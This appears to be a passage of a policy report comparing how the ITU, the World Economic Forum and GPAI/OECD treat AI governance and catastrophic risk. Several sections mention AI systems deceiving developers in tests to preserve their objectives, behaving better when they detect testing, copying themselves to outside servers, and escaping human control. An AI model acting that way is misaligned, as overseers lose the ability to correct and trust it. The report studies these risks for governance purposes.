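| Condition for approval | Nobody raises a point of substance, or the group resolves the points raised | At least 70% of the governments that reply are in favour, and no government at the final meeting objects |

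Most Recommendations take the quicker route, but a standard on dangerous AI abilities would probably have policy implications, especially if it set a level at which a developer should withhold a model. It would then have to take the slower route, where one determined government could block it at the last meeting. One government can also stop GPAI's Plenary from publishing a report.

Recommendations are voluntary, but they can be hard to avoid once enough products depend on them. The certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website follow an ITU standard called X.509. If a site used something else, its visitors would see a warning or an error. H.264, a common video format, became widespread in much the same way.

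Governments add to that pressure when they buy and regulate. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a country must generally base its technical regulations on relevant international standards. A separate agreement sets a similar rule for public purchasing by the governments that have joined it. For example, a transport ministry that wants AI cameras for its railway stations but has no specialists may copy an ITU Recommendation into the tender because the text is free and has international approval. Companies that helped draft the Recommendation would already make compliant cameras, while a rival might need a year to redesign its product.

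The ITU cannot impose its standards, but they can spread through contracts and national laws. Accountability critics have reason to worry about this, since a rule that looks technical can settle questions about surveillance or privacy without a vote in any parliament. It is also an opportunity for safety critics, because a good standard for testing frontier models could spread the same way. That standard would spread more slowly among the few companies that build those models, which sell largely to private customers and can set their own tests.

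### Benchmarks for foundation models

The ITU already has a standard on benchmarking foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The standard, F.748.44, dates from March 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed method of scoring the answers. Without a shared testing method, two companies can each claim to have the best model by choosing problems on which their own does well.

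Whether such a standard helps prevent a catastrophe depends on what it measures. A performance benchmark might give two models the same 1,000 questions in Swahili and count the correct answers. A high score makes a model more attractive to buyers. To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators might give one group of volunteers a model and another group only an internet search engine, ask both to plan steps in a harmless substitute for making a virus, and compare the results. A high score on this test is a reason to withhold the model or add safeguards.

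The second kind of test is also much harder to standardise. If the problems are public, a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those problems, and a detailed list of dangerous tasks could help an attacker. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Leaked questions also inflate scores on performance benchmarks, but the consequence there is that customers get a less capable model than they expected.

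Even with a benchmark, someone must still decide which results are too dangerous and what a developer must do about them. F.748.44 cannot oblige OpenAI or any other company to run a test, publish the score or delay a release. The standard therefore should not count as evidence that the ITU has dealt with catastrophic risk. It does show that the ITU's members consider testing foundation models part of their remit, which would make it harder for them to argue that dangerous-capability testing lies outside it.

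### AI for Good and the UN dialogue

The ITU's best-known work on AI is AI for Good. The ITU held the first summit in Geneva in 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions. It aimed to find practical uses of AI for problems such as hunger and disease. During the pandemic the event moved online and became a year-round programme of talks and contests. The summit has since returned to Geneva as a large event with speeches, workshops and robot demonstrations.

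The AI for Good summit resembles a trade fair combined with a UN conference, where start-ups compete for attention, companies show products, and officials look for projects to bring home. In 2025, more than 11,000 people from 169 countries attended the summit and a linked meeting on the information society, according to IT-Online (2025). Bogdan-Martin urged them to treat AI "not as an end, but as a means to do good". More than 50 UN bodies support AI for Good, and its online network has over 55,000 members.

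AI for Good has no power to adopt rules, and its name and purpose favour applications over dangers. A researcher whose model spots crop disease fits the programme more easily than one who thinks companies should stop training larger models. Speakers can raise catastrophic risk, but that doesn't commit the ITU to work on it. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a new AI for Good Global Commission added senior figures from companies including Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft.

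The summit has gradually given more time to rules for AI. In 2024 the ITU added a day on AI governance, and in 2025 it held an AI Governance Dialogue, where ministers, regulators, companies and researchers compared their approaches. These discussions could inform later decisions, but participants had no mandate to negotiate an agreement.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a firmer basis, because the General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with the scientific panel on AI (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, back to back with the AI for Good summit. The UN event is easy to confuse with the ITU's own dialogue of the year before, which had a similar name and was also held in Geneva.

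The ITU shares the secretariat for the UN dialogue and the panel with UNESCO and the UN's technology office. These bodies helped run the consultation before the July meeting. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN chaired the process. The ITU says it also took "an active role" in selecting the scientific panel's members. That gave it some influence over who assesses the evidence on AI, including evidence about loss of control, but it has no authority to write the panel's findings.

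A secretariat can affect an agenda in small ways, such as through the order of sessions or the summary of a consultation. The UN dialogue still differs considerably from AI for Good, because all member states have a place in it and its chairs answer to them. If the dialogue neglects catastrophic risk, most of the responsibility lies with governments. Aragba-Akpore (2026) reports in *AI beckons to everyone everywhere* that the dialogue emphasised science-based cooperation on challenges such as trust, equity and accessibility. It will reconvene in New York in May 2027, away from AI for Good and its exhibitors.

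### The limits of a treaty body

The ITU's members can agree on binding rules when their interests align, as they have for radio. If two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same frequency, both may lose their signal, so each has a selfish reason to follow the Radio Regulations. A government that lets its frontier AI companies neglect safety faces no such immediate penalty. It may hope to gain a lead over its rivals, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone.

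Member states could in principle use the ITU's treaty-making powers for AI. They would have to agree on a text at a treaty conference, and each would then decide whether to accept it. They last tried to extend a treaty into a contested area in Dubai in 2012, when they revised the International Telecommunication Regulations. Disputes over provisions related to the internet split the membership, and 89 states signed the new text at the conference while 55, including the United States, did not.

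That quarrel was still unresolved before the Doha conference. Some governments wanted to reopen negotiations on the regulations and others wanted to end the review, according to CircleID. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed both new negotiations and any wider role for the ITU in running the internet, because it feared that governments would displace the technical bodies that already run it. Many of the same governments and companies would probably object to an ITU treaty on AI for similar reasons.

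Alexander, a former American official who managed the end of US government oversight of the internet's naming system, thinks these conflicts are fading and that the ITU can now concentrate on connecting people. Her account favours the American position, but she is right that connectivity has wider support among ITU members than any plan to regulate technology.

Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, has acknowledged that binding global frameworks for AI are out of reach for now. This fits the ITU's preference for standards and training, which governments can accept without giving up control. The ITU could still attempt a good deal in the meantime. For example, a voluntary standard for reporting when an AI agent escapes its operators' control would need no treaty. Adel Darwish of Bahrain, whom member states elected in Doha, will succeed Lamanauskas in January 2027.

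## What does the World Economic Forum do on AI, and who pays for it?

The Forum brings executives and officials together to discuss AI, publishes reports on how to use and govern it, and runs a membership network called the AI Global Alliance. Companies pay for most of the Forum's work and help write some of its main AI reports. The Forum cannot make rules, so its influence depends on whether the people it brings together change what their own companies and governments do.

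### What companies pay

Fees from partners and members made up 61% of the World Economic Forum's income in the year to June 2025, according to its annual report.

| Source of income | CHF million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership and membership fees | 286.7 | 61% |
| Fees for taking part in meetings | 39.6 | 8% |
| Restricted funds, tied to particular projects | 61.1 | 13% |
| Other | 81.0 | 17% |

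The Forum had 925 partner companies at the time. If they had paid all the fees in the first row, the average would have been about CHF 310,000 per company, close to the price of one full unit at the ITU. Some of those fees came from members that are not partners, so the average is only a rough guide to what a company pays.

Total income has risen by almost half since 2021, when it was CHF 315.5 million. Part of that rise is recovery from the pandemic, since the Forum earned no participation fees in 2021. The accounts divide spending into staff, office and activity costs, and restructuring. They don't show how much the Forum spends on AI or which donors pay for it.

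Partners pay fees for access to the Forum's meetings, expert communities and projects. The World Economic Forum's *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures*, part of its latest annual report, lists "greater focus on value delivery to partners" among the year's priorities. Before the 2026 Davos meeting, staff also received training that reinforced a "partner-centric mindset". Because the Forum depends on these fees, it has a financial reason to choose AI projects that companies find useful, but none of this proves that a partner can block a report.

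### Who runs the Forum

According to the World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance*, the trustees oversee the Forum's mission and a Managing Board of senior staff runs the organisation day to day. Companies are even better represented on the smaller Governing Board than among the trustees as a whole. The Forum's annual report of September 2026 lists six trustees as Governing Board members. Five hold posts at BlackRock, Roche, the insurer AXA, the consultancy Bain and the engineering company Siemens. The sixth, Zhu Min, advises a Chinese think tank. AXA's chief executive, Thomas Buberl, had left the board by then, as Swissinfo's *Axa CEO Thomas Buberl leaves WEF board* (2026) reported in August.

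Klaus Schwab, who had led the Forum for more than five decades, resigned in April 2025 amid whistleblower allegations. An investigation that ended in August found no material wrongdoing by him, and the World Economic Forum (2025) then named Laurence Fink and André Hoffmann as interim co-chairs. Børge Brende, the president and chief executive, stepped down in February 2026, and Alois Zwinggi, a long-serving manager, became his interim replacement, according to the World Economic Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026). Hoffmann wants to strengthen the board now that the founder has gone, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026).

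On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank (ECB). Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reported that she will start in the second half of March 2027 and that Fink and Hoffmann will stay until then. Lagarde has spent most of the past two decades in public office, so the Forum will no longer have a serving company executive in the chair. It is too early to know how this will affect its AI work. In a message to ECB staff, she mentioned technology only as one of several global challenges, according to The Brussels Times' *Christine Lagarde elected president of World Economic Forum* (2026).

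### From early councils to the Alliance

The Forum's current AI work grew out of its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which opened in San Francisco in 2017. The "fourth industrial revolution" was Schwab's term for the combined effect of AI, robotics, biotechnology and other new technologies. Staff at the centre worked with governments and companies to draft policies and test them in pilot projects. According to the Forum's latest annual report, there is now a network of 23 independent centres, including five in France, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates that the Forum launched at Davos in 2026.

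Even before that, the Forum took advice from scientists who worried about losing control of AI. Stuart Russell, who later worked with GPAI, was vice-chair of the Forum's Council on AI and Robotics. He also led a Forum project with the economist Daniel Susskind on what people might do in an economy where machines perform most of today's work. The vice-chair role was advisory and gave Russell no control over the Forum's programme, but it shows that the Forum was willing to give one of these scientists a senior position.

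After the release of ChatGPT, the Forum turned to generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). It held a summit in San Francisco in April 2023, which led to 30 proposals known as the Presidio Recommendations. On 15 June the World Economic Forum (2023) announced the AI Governance Alliance, to work on "safe systems and technologies", "sustainable applications and transformation", and "resilient governance and regulation".

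The Forum chose to announce the Alliance with four endorsements from executives at large technology companies, namely Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM. It had also invited universities, regulators and civil society to join. Nick Clegg of Meta argued in his endorsement that companies should develop powerful technologies openly. About a month later, Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download.

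IBM and Accenture became the Alliance's "knowledge partners" and led it with the Forum, according to the Technical University of Munich, one of whose professors took part. A knowledge partner supplies staff and expertise to a Forum project and helps write its reports. The Forum gets people who know how companies use AI, and two companies that sell AI consulting get to help write advice that their own clients may follow. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, is also a trustee of the Forum.

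The Alliance grew quickly. In June 2024 it had more than 350 members from over 280 organisations, according to the World Economic Forum's *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence* (2024). The Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* gives a later count of 603 members from more than 500 organisations, and its *AI Global Alliance* gives over 1,200 individuals and 600 organisations. The larger of these two counts is probably the newer. Members are individuals, so a big company can have several.

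### How "Governance" left the name

The Forum renamed the AI Governance Alliance the AI Global Alliance between May 2025 and March 2026, keeping the initials AIGA. The dates come from two versions of the Forum's official biography of Cathy Li, who runs the alliance. The earlier version uses the old name, and the later one, on the Forum's website, uses the new name.

The Forum's timeline of the Alliance omits the renaming and uses the new name even for the 2023 launch. There is no direct evidence that the Forum dropped "Governance" to please companies or an American government hostile to AI regulation, though a critic might suspect either motive. The new name could equally reflect a wider range of projects.

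The Alliance is now part of a Centre for AI Excellence, and its three original areas of work have become seven. They include AI and energy, "AI-First Enterprises", national competitiveness, and a programme that recognises companies for successful uses of AI. Governance and regulation is still one of the seven, but "Safe systems and technologies" is not. The closest match is "Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities". The Forum has not abandoned safety, since this group still brings together chief scientists and AI developers to work on "technical guardrails".

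The Alliance's publications show a similar shift. Its timeline lists seven reports from the first half of 2026, and none has "governance", "regulation" or "safety" in its title. They cover subjects such as business transformation, investment in national AI infrastructure and opportunities in Asia. Titles are a crude measure, because a report on adopting AI can still discuss safety well. The shift began before the renaming. In January 2025, the Alliance published a report on AI competitiveness and a series on AI in different industries.

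### The briefing papers of January 2024

The Alliance's first major publications were three briefing papers, which the Forum released during the 2024 Davos meeting. The Forum wrote two with IBM's consulting arm and the third with Accenture.

The paper on safe systems, the *Presidio AI Framework*, is mainly for companies that build or adapt generative models. It divides a model's life into stages, from gathering data to everyday use, and matches safeguards to each. During development, for instance, it recommends that companies hire people to attack the model and look for dangerous behaviour. On release, it recommends that they document the model's limits and restrict certain uses.

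The framework's main advice is to "shift left", a software engineering term for dealing with problems earlier in the process. For example, if a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent and the developer fixes this before release, the fix protects everyone who later builds a product on the model. Otherwise, each company that builds on it needs its own filter, and some won't add one.

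Following this advice would cost some of the Forum's partners money. The developer would pay for the testing, while much of the benefit would go to companies further down the supply chain. Finding a serious problem could also delay a release. But the framework is voluntary, and the developer decides when a model is safe enough. GPAI's detection proposal from the previous year was stricter because it set a condition for release.

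The second paper is for companies that want to use generative AI. It advises them to choose projects by their business value and whether the organisation is ready for them, and to make particular people responsible for the results. Following this advice would take some management time, but a company would do it mainly in the hope of making more money.

The third paper, written mainly for governments, compares national approaches to regulation and recommends that countries coordinate them. It also calls for poorer countries to have more say in decisions about AI. More consistent rules would make it harder for a company to avoid regulation by moving. They would also save multinational companies the cost of complying with dozens of laws, so most of the Forum's partners could easily support this advice.

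The World Economic Forum's press release *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) emphasised access to AI over safety. It named wider digital divides as the main danger and called for "a global effort" to prevent them. Li made the same argument in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*, her article on the papers. The Alliance wanted poorer countries to have better data, more computing power and models suited to local needs. This would be expensive, and the Forum did not ask any particular company to pay for it.

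### Advice on AI agents

The Alliance has since published three reports on AI agents: an introduction in December 2024, a guide to evaluation and governance in November 2025, and a "playbook" for companies in May 2026. The Forum wrote the second, *AI Agents in Action: Foundations for Evaluation and Governance*, with Capgemini, a French consultancy. The guide is mainly for organisations that plan to deploy agents.

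The guide recommends that an organisation describe an agent before deciding how to control it. The description should include the agent's role, independence, predictability and authority, and the complexity of its surroundings. The organisation then tests the agent, assesses what could go wrong, and chooses safeguards to match. Safeguards should be stricter for agents with more independence and authority.

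A hotel group, for example, might want an agent to handle refunds. If the agent only drafts decisions for a clerk to approve, a record of its drafts may be enough. If it pays guests without a clerk's approval, the group should limit how much it can spend, monitor it constantly and make sure staff can stop it. The group might start with the first version and move to the second only after several months of good results.

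If the hotel followed this advice, it would have to keep paying clerks during those months. The advice would cost the companies that build frontier models much less, though they might sell their agents more slowly. Capgemini and other consultancies could gain, since many of their clients would need help with the tests.

The advice also offers some protection against loss of control. An agent with few permissions and a working off switch can do less damage than one with access to everything, whatever the reason it goes wrong. But a guide for customers takes effect only once an agent is on the market, so it would do little about one that escapes from a laboratory during testing.

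### AI at Davos in January 2026

The annual meeting in Davos is the main source of the Forum's influence. Nearly 3,000 leaders from more than 130 countries attended in January 2026, according to the Forum's annual report. A minister can meet the heads of several AI companies there in one afternoon, often in private. Outsiders can watch many of the public sessions, and the Forum counted 32 million views of its livestreams that year.

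The official programme included a session on human-level AI, called "The Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in which the editor of *The Economist* interviewed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei expected AI to match the best human experts in many fields within a year or two, while Hassabis gave even odds of human-level AI by the end of the decade. Both said they would prefer slower progress, so that society had more time to prepare. Amodei argued that competition with rival countries made it hard to slow down.

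In another session, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI as an agent that can make its own decisions, and asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. The Forum therefore does host discussion of such subjects. The same month, it published its *Global Risks Report*, based on a survey of more than 1,300 experts.

Some of the other conversations were more comfortable for the companies. Fink interviewed Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. BlackRock, which Fink runs, invests in data centres through a partnership that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. An interviewer with no money at stake would have been better placed to ask whether these companies should build more slowly.

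The public sessions were discussions, with no text to negotiate and no vote. Amodei and Hassabis could both say they wanted more time and then continue their work at the same speed. Private meetings may have had more effect, but they are much harder for outsiders to assess.

### Has any government or company changed a rule?

The clearest example of the Forum's influence on government AI policy is a set of British guidelines for public bodies that buy AI systems. The government developed them with the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and published them in June 2020, before the Alliance existed. They advise officials to assess the risks and the quality of the data before choosing a supplier. The guidelines are not law, but they gave civil servants official advice on a subject many of them knew little about.

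The network's centre in Kigali also helped Rwanda's government prepare a national AI policy, which the cabinet approved in April 2023. Germany's development agency and The Future Society, a non-profit, worked on it too. Paula Ingabire, the minister responsible for the policy, is a trustee of the Forum.

There is much less evidence that the Alliance itself has had an effect. The technology section of the Forum's latest annual report does not name a law, regulation or company policy that changed because of its AI work. This doesn't prove that the Alliance has had no effect, since a regulator may borrow an idea from a workshop without crediting it, and a company may quietly adopt a safeguard from the *Presidio AI Framework*. But the Forum has good reason to publicise its successes, and elsewhere in the same report it notes that San Francisco formally included one of the Forum's projects in the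 city's climate plan.

The Forum has also persuaded companies to make expensive commitments. More than 100 companies in its First Movers Coalition have agreed to buy low-carbon products in industries such as steel and aviation, to help create a market for them. The products often cost more than the ordinary kind, but the companies hope that larger orders will bring prices down. The Forum puts the total demand at $19 billion. None of the Alliance's seven areas of work includes a comparable pledge on AI, such as a promise to buy only from developers that let outsiders test their models.

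## How do the three bodies treat catastrophic risk in their own texts?

None of the three bodies denies catastrophic risk in its recent texts. The Forum has warned of it most strongly, the ITU's secretary-general has become more willing to mention it, and GPAI's ministers left it out of the summary of their February 2026 Council meeting. All three mostly offer remedies for other problems, such as jobs, skills and access to AI.

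A fair comparison needs similar material from each body: a statement its leaders made or approved, and a detailed account of what AI might do. For the ITU, these are Doreen Bogdan-Martin's keynotes at two AI for Good summits and the ITU's annual report on AI governance. For GPAI, they are the ministers' summary and the OECD's work on possible futures for AI. The last three editions of the Forum's *Global Risks Report*, published every January, show how its account of AI has changed.

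### The ITU's keynotes

In *Keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025*, Bogdan-Martin (2025) said that the biggest risk "isn't AI eliminating the human race". She was more worried about the race to put AI everywhere without understanding what that would mean for people and the planet. She ranked the risk of extinction lower but did not deny that it was real.

Moments later, she described AI prototypes that had learned to deceive their developers in tests to preserve their own objectives. She called this "a chilling reminder" of the stakes "if we build systems that we cannot fully control". Such deception is one of the main ways loss of control could begin, because it hides a system's aims from the people who could correct it. In the same speech, then, she ranked extinction below another danger and described with alarm how extinction might come about.

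The two passages are compatible, because a deceptive system can do far more damage when companies put AI agents in hospitals and power grids before understanding them. Bogdan-Martin didn't make that connection. She said the risk that kept her awake at night was that AI would leave the most vulnerable further behind, at a time when 2.6 billion people were offline.

Her remedies in 2025 were skills, governance that includes every country, and technical standards. She had good reasons for them. Of the member states that replied to an ITU survey, 85% had no AI policy or strategy. Farmers in West Africa had stopped trusting an app that misdiagnosed their livestock because its developers had trained it on foreign breeds. But she proposed nothing specific about systems that deceive their developers.

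A year later, the day after the UN's first dialogue on AI governance ended, Bogdan-Martin (2026) went further in *Keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit 2026*. She said that AI agents might soon edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight, and that some people warned the next AI system could be "the last one we are ever able to control". She neither endorsed nor rejected this warning, and she did not repeat her remark about extinction.

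She answered the warning by appealing to human "agency", the power to decide whether, when and how AI acts for us. She argued that technology has agency only "if and when we humans decide to give it". This is a weak reply, because people who warn about loss of control worry about systems that keep acting after humans have decided they should stop. The deceptive prototypes in her previous keynote are a good reason to doubt that a human decision will always be enough.

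Most of the examples in the 2026 speech concerned access and education. An engineer in Lagos had built an offline speech recognition system for Kiswahili, which could help pregnant women who would get worse medical advice from a chatbot in that language than in English. An ITU-led coalition offers more than 200 AI courses. The proposal most relevant to catastrophic risk was for identity standards for AI agents, which the ITU's experts are already drafting.

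It is significant that Bogdan-Martin raised the subject at an event devoted to useful applications. But apart from the identity standards, neither speech announced any work on keeping control of advanced AI.

### The ITU's governance report

The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* deals with existential risk more directly. It describes a "global worst-case scenario" in which the extinction or marginalisation of humanity permanently halts human development, and two ways AI might cause this.

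Under the "decisive" hypothesis, advanced AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event, for example because people cannot control a superintelligent system. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses and cannot recover. For example, over ten years AI-assisted fraud could ruin several banks, fake videos could discredit two elections, and cyberattacks could repeatedly cut off electricity. A country might survive any one of these, but a government that had lost its revenue and the public's trust might not survive the next disruption.

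The accumulative hypothesis partly reconciles the views of safety critics and accountability critics. If it is right, work on fraud or disinformation could also reduce catastrophic risk. But a body's project on present harms counts as work on catastrophe only if the body has some idea of how those harms could combine.

The ITU does not take a side on how likely catastrophic risks are. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others consider it a global priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The ITU is firmer about testing. It says that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone having programmed them, and that current tests, often only "spot-checks", frequently fail to rule them out.

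They conclude that rules should require rigorous evaluations, including "safety cases". In a safety case, the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that it is unacceptable. For instance, a company might have to show that its new model cannot copy itself to outside servers, or that its staff would detect and stop any attempt. If the evidence were poor, the company would have to improve its safeguards or delay the release. The report also discusses ways for one party to verify another's claims about how it trained and tested a model.

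Mandatory safety cases would do much more to prevent a catastrophe than anything in the two keynotes. The ITU cannot impose them, but it could draft a voluntary standard for what a safety case should contain. The review of its AI programme that Bogdan-Martin sent to the Council in March 2026 describes no such project, so the ITU has published this remedy without starting work on it.

### How the Forum ranks risks

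The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* combines a survey with chapters that Forum staff wrote after consulting experts. It defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. In August and September 2025, the Forum asked academics, executives, officials and others in its network about 33 such risks. According to the method appendix, it received 1,564 responses and used 1,302 after removing some, such as duplicates and those that took less than two minutes.

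For 2026, each survey respondent chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis. For the next two years and the next ten, respondents scored the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth for 2026, 30th over two years and fifth over ten. No other risk rose as far between the two-year and ten-year lists.

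AI ranked eighth among risks for 2026 but 30th over two years because the first ranking counts votes for the leading risk and the second averages everyone's scores. Only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, chose AI as the leading risk for 2026, but that was enough for eighth place because most risks attracted very few votes. The same 50 people have little effect on an average.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks low over two years because respondents see its dangers as distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. The second explanation fits the list well. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, respondents could count the result under "infectious diseases", which includes the release of man-made pathogens, or under "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards". They could count a war that began with an AI error as armed conflict.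 The AI entry may therefore miss the most extreme harms that AI could cause.

The same entry also includes many harms that are far from catastrophic. The World Economic Forum defines it as negative consequences of advances in AI, intended or not, for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". A respondent who expects millions of office workers to lose their jobs could give AI a high score without believing that it might kill anyone. Its fifth place in the ten-year ranking therefore does not prove that the Forum's network fears catastrophe.

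| Edition | People surveyed | Risks listed | AI's rank over two years | AI's rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nearly 1,500 | 34 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | More than 900 | 33 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | More than 1,300 | 33 | 30th | 5th |

AI's position has barely changed in three years. The number of respondents varied a good deal, as the World Economic Forum and IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon* reported for the two earlier editions, so a move of one or two places means little. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) noted that AI had slipped to 31st in the two-year ranking and warned against "complacency".

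### What a severity ranking can show

A ranking like this is useful for finding out what experienced people worry about and how soon they expect trouble, but much less useful for judging rare, extreme events. The scale stops at 7, so a respondent might give the same score to a deep recession and to human extinction.

The severity question also doesn't cover how probable a disaster is. Suppose a respondent thinks that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years and will otherwise do modest harm. She might answer 7 because of the worst case, or 3 because she expects modest harm. The Forum couldn't learn what she believes from either score. Yet with about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which few of the other risks on the list could match.

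Averaging also hides disagreement. If ten people out of 100 give AI a 7 and the other 90 give it a 3, the average is 3.4. A risk that all 100 people score at 4 would rank higher, even though none of them expects it to be disastrous. The ten might be alarmists or they might know something the others don't, but the ranking is the same either way.

The World Economic Forum has recognised part of this problem. Its *Global Risks Report 2024* suggested that natural disasters unrelated to weather ranked 33rd over ten years partly because of "the nature of such a tail risk", meaning an unlikely but extreme event. The category, which includes asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions in the 2026 edition, ranks 33rd again there. This low rank does not imply that a large asteroid strike would be a minor event.

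*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that handles such risks better. In it, 272 AI experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks separately. The survey was a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The experts expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The Forum's survey could not have separated these dangers because it had a single entry for AI. The two groups' answers aren't directly comparable, though, because people who specialise in AI may worry about it more than others do.

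### What the Forum's writers say about AI

The chapters are a better guide than the ranking to how the Forum treats catastrophic risk, although according to a disclaimer the findings do not necessarily represent the Forum's views. The 2026 edition has a section called "AI at large", with parts on jobs, human purpose and military use.

The part about jobs describes a future in which productivity and unemployment rise together. It cites one estimate that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs in the United States within five years, and another that the world will gain a net 78 million jobs by 2030. The part about purpose considers what happens to people who no longer need to work, and to public debate when nobody can tell real videos from fake ones. These problems could be very serious, but most would not be catastrophic.

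The section on purpose contains a much stronger claim near its end: "The ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems." According to the paper, this doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Human influence over the economy, culture and government could slowly erode as AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure take over more of what people do. A city might let AI systems take over its budget, then its hiring and then its police rotas, each time for a sensible reason, until no official could run the city without them.

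The Forum's writers support this argument by citing *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues whose subtitle refers to "systemic existential risks". They also warn that companies that use AI agents to develop better agents may stop understanding their own systems. Both concerns are mainstream among safety critics, and the Forum presents them without ridicule.

The military part describes the risk that rival automated systems could start a war by technical error as especially urgent, because some countries have begun to use AI in parts of their nuclear command systems. It also covers the risk that small groups could use AI to design biological weapons. The section therefore includes misuse, loss of control and escalation, which is more than either ITU keynote or the GPAI summary does.

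But a hurried reader could easily miss the warning about control. It takes up two paragraphs under the heading "Purpose in drift", after passages on loneliness and the water that data centres use. The three summary bullet points at the start of the section mention unequal economies, loss of purpose and military escalation, but not loss of control, even though the text calls it the ultimate threat.

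The remedies are also a poor match for the warning. The section's "Actions for today" begin with retraining workers and planning for job changes, followed by better monitoring of social and labour-market risks, digital infrastructure, AI in more languages and support for the unemployed. Only the final paragraph covers minimum standards for safety and transparency, which the writers say would need cooperation like that on nuclear or biological weapons. The writers do not ask AI developers to test for dangerous abilities or to limit the use of agents in their own research.

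The 2024 edition was more specific. Its section "AI in charge" listed proposals such as licensing the most powerful models, restricting access to computing power by tier, and requiring companies to disclose incidents. It acknowledged that licences could entrench market leaders. It also criticised the industry for not regulating itself consistently, noting that companies had cut responsible AI teams early in layoffs. For the "most existential" risks, it called for mutual restraint between the major powers.

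The Forum warned more sharply about control in 2026 than in 2024, but the remedies it proposed were vaguer. This might reflect a change of priorities, but the Forum chooses new themes for each edition, and the 2026 section covered labour markets as well as security. The comparison shows that the Forum can publish concrete proposals on frontier AI.

### GPAI's ministers and the OECD's experts

The ministers' summary of GPAI's Council meeting on 20 February 2026, as published by the OECD, does not use the word "risk" or refer to catastrophe, extinction, misuse or loss of control. Its closest references to risk are the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and a plan to continue analysing AI agents. By contrast, it uses "harness" or "harnessing" three times, always about AI's benefits or potential.

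The omission is partly excusable. The Council met alongside India's AI Impact Summit, which emphasised the benefits of AI, and a short summary cannot include everything ministers discussed. Their priorities also include the Hiroshima reporting framework, so GPAI's work addresses catastrophic risk indirectly. Even so, none of the six key future projects listed in the summary is mainly about preventing a catastrophe, which makes the omission hard to dismiss as a matter of wording.

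The OECD's experts have gone further than the ministers. By March 2023, its foresight staff had a project on "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks", which the OECD (2023) listed as related work after an expert discussion of future risks from AI. The Expert Group on AI Futures then used research, discussion and a survey of its members to identify 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD (2024). The resulting report cut each list to ten.

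The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) lists ten priority risks, including sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power, and incidents in critical systems. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* also highlights races in which developers put speed before safety. The policy priorities include investment in AI safety and "red lines", limits that no developer or user may cross. A government might, for example, forbid anyone to release a model that can copy itself without permission. Such red lines would be directly relevant to catastrophic risk, but the experts could only recommend them.

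Experts and officials at a meeting in November 2024 were also notably divided over how likely and urgent the risks of artificial general intelligence were, according to Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*. Some worried about losing human control. Emerj is a market research firm whose head attended, so this is one participant's impression. It is plausible, though, and would help explain why a partnership that works by consensus avoids strong statements on the subject.

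The OECD (2025) reported that the futures group had a more practical discussion that month. Members considered how to bring the findings of an international scientific report on advanced AI safety into policymaking. They also discussed when developers should release models openly, since openness can conflict with safety, and concluded that this depends on the case and needs more research.

In February 2026, the month of the Council meeting, the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it continues at its recent pace, AI systems in 2030 could complete many professional tasks on a computer that take a person about a month. If it accelerates, they could match or surpass people at most or all mental work.

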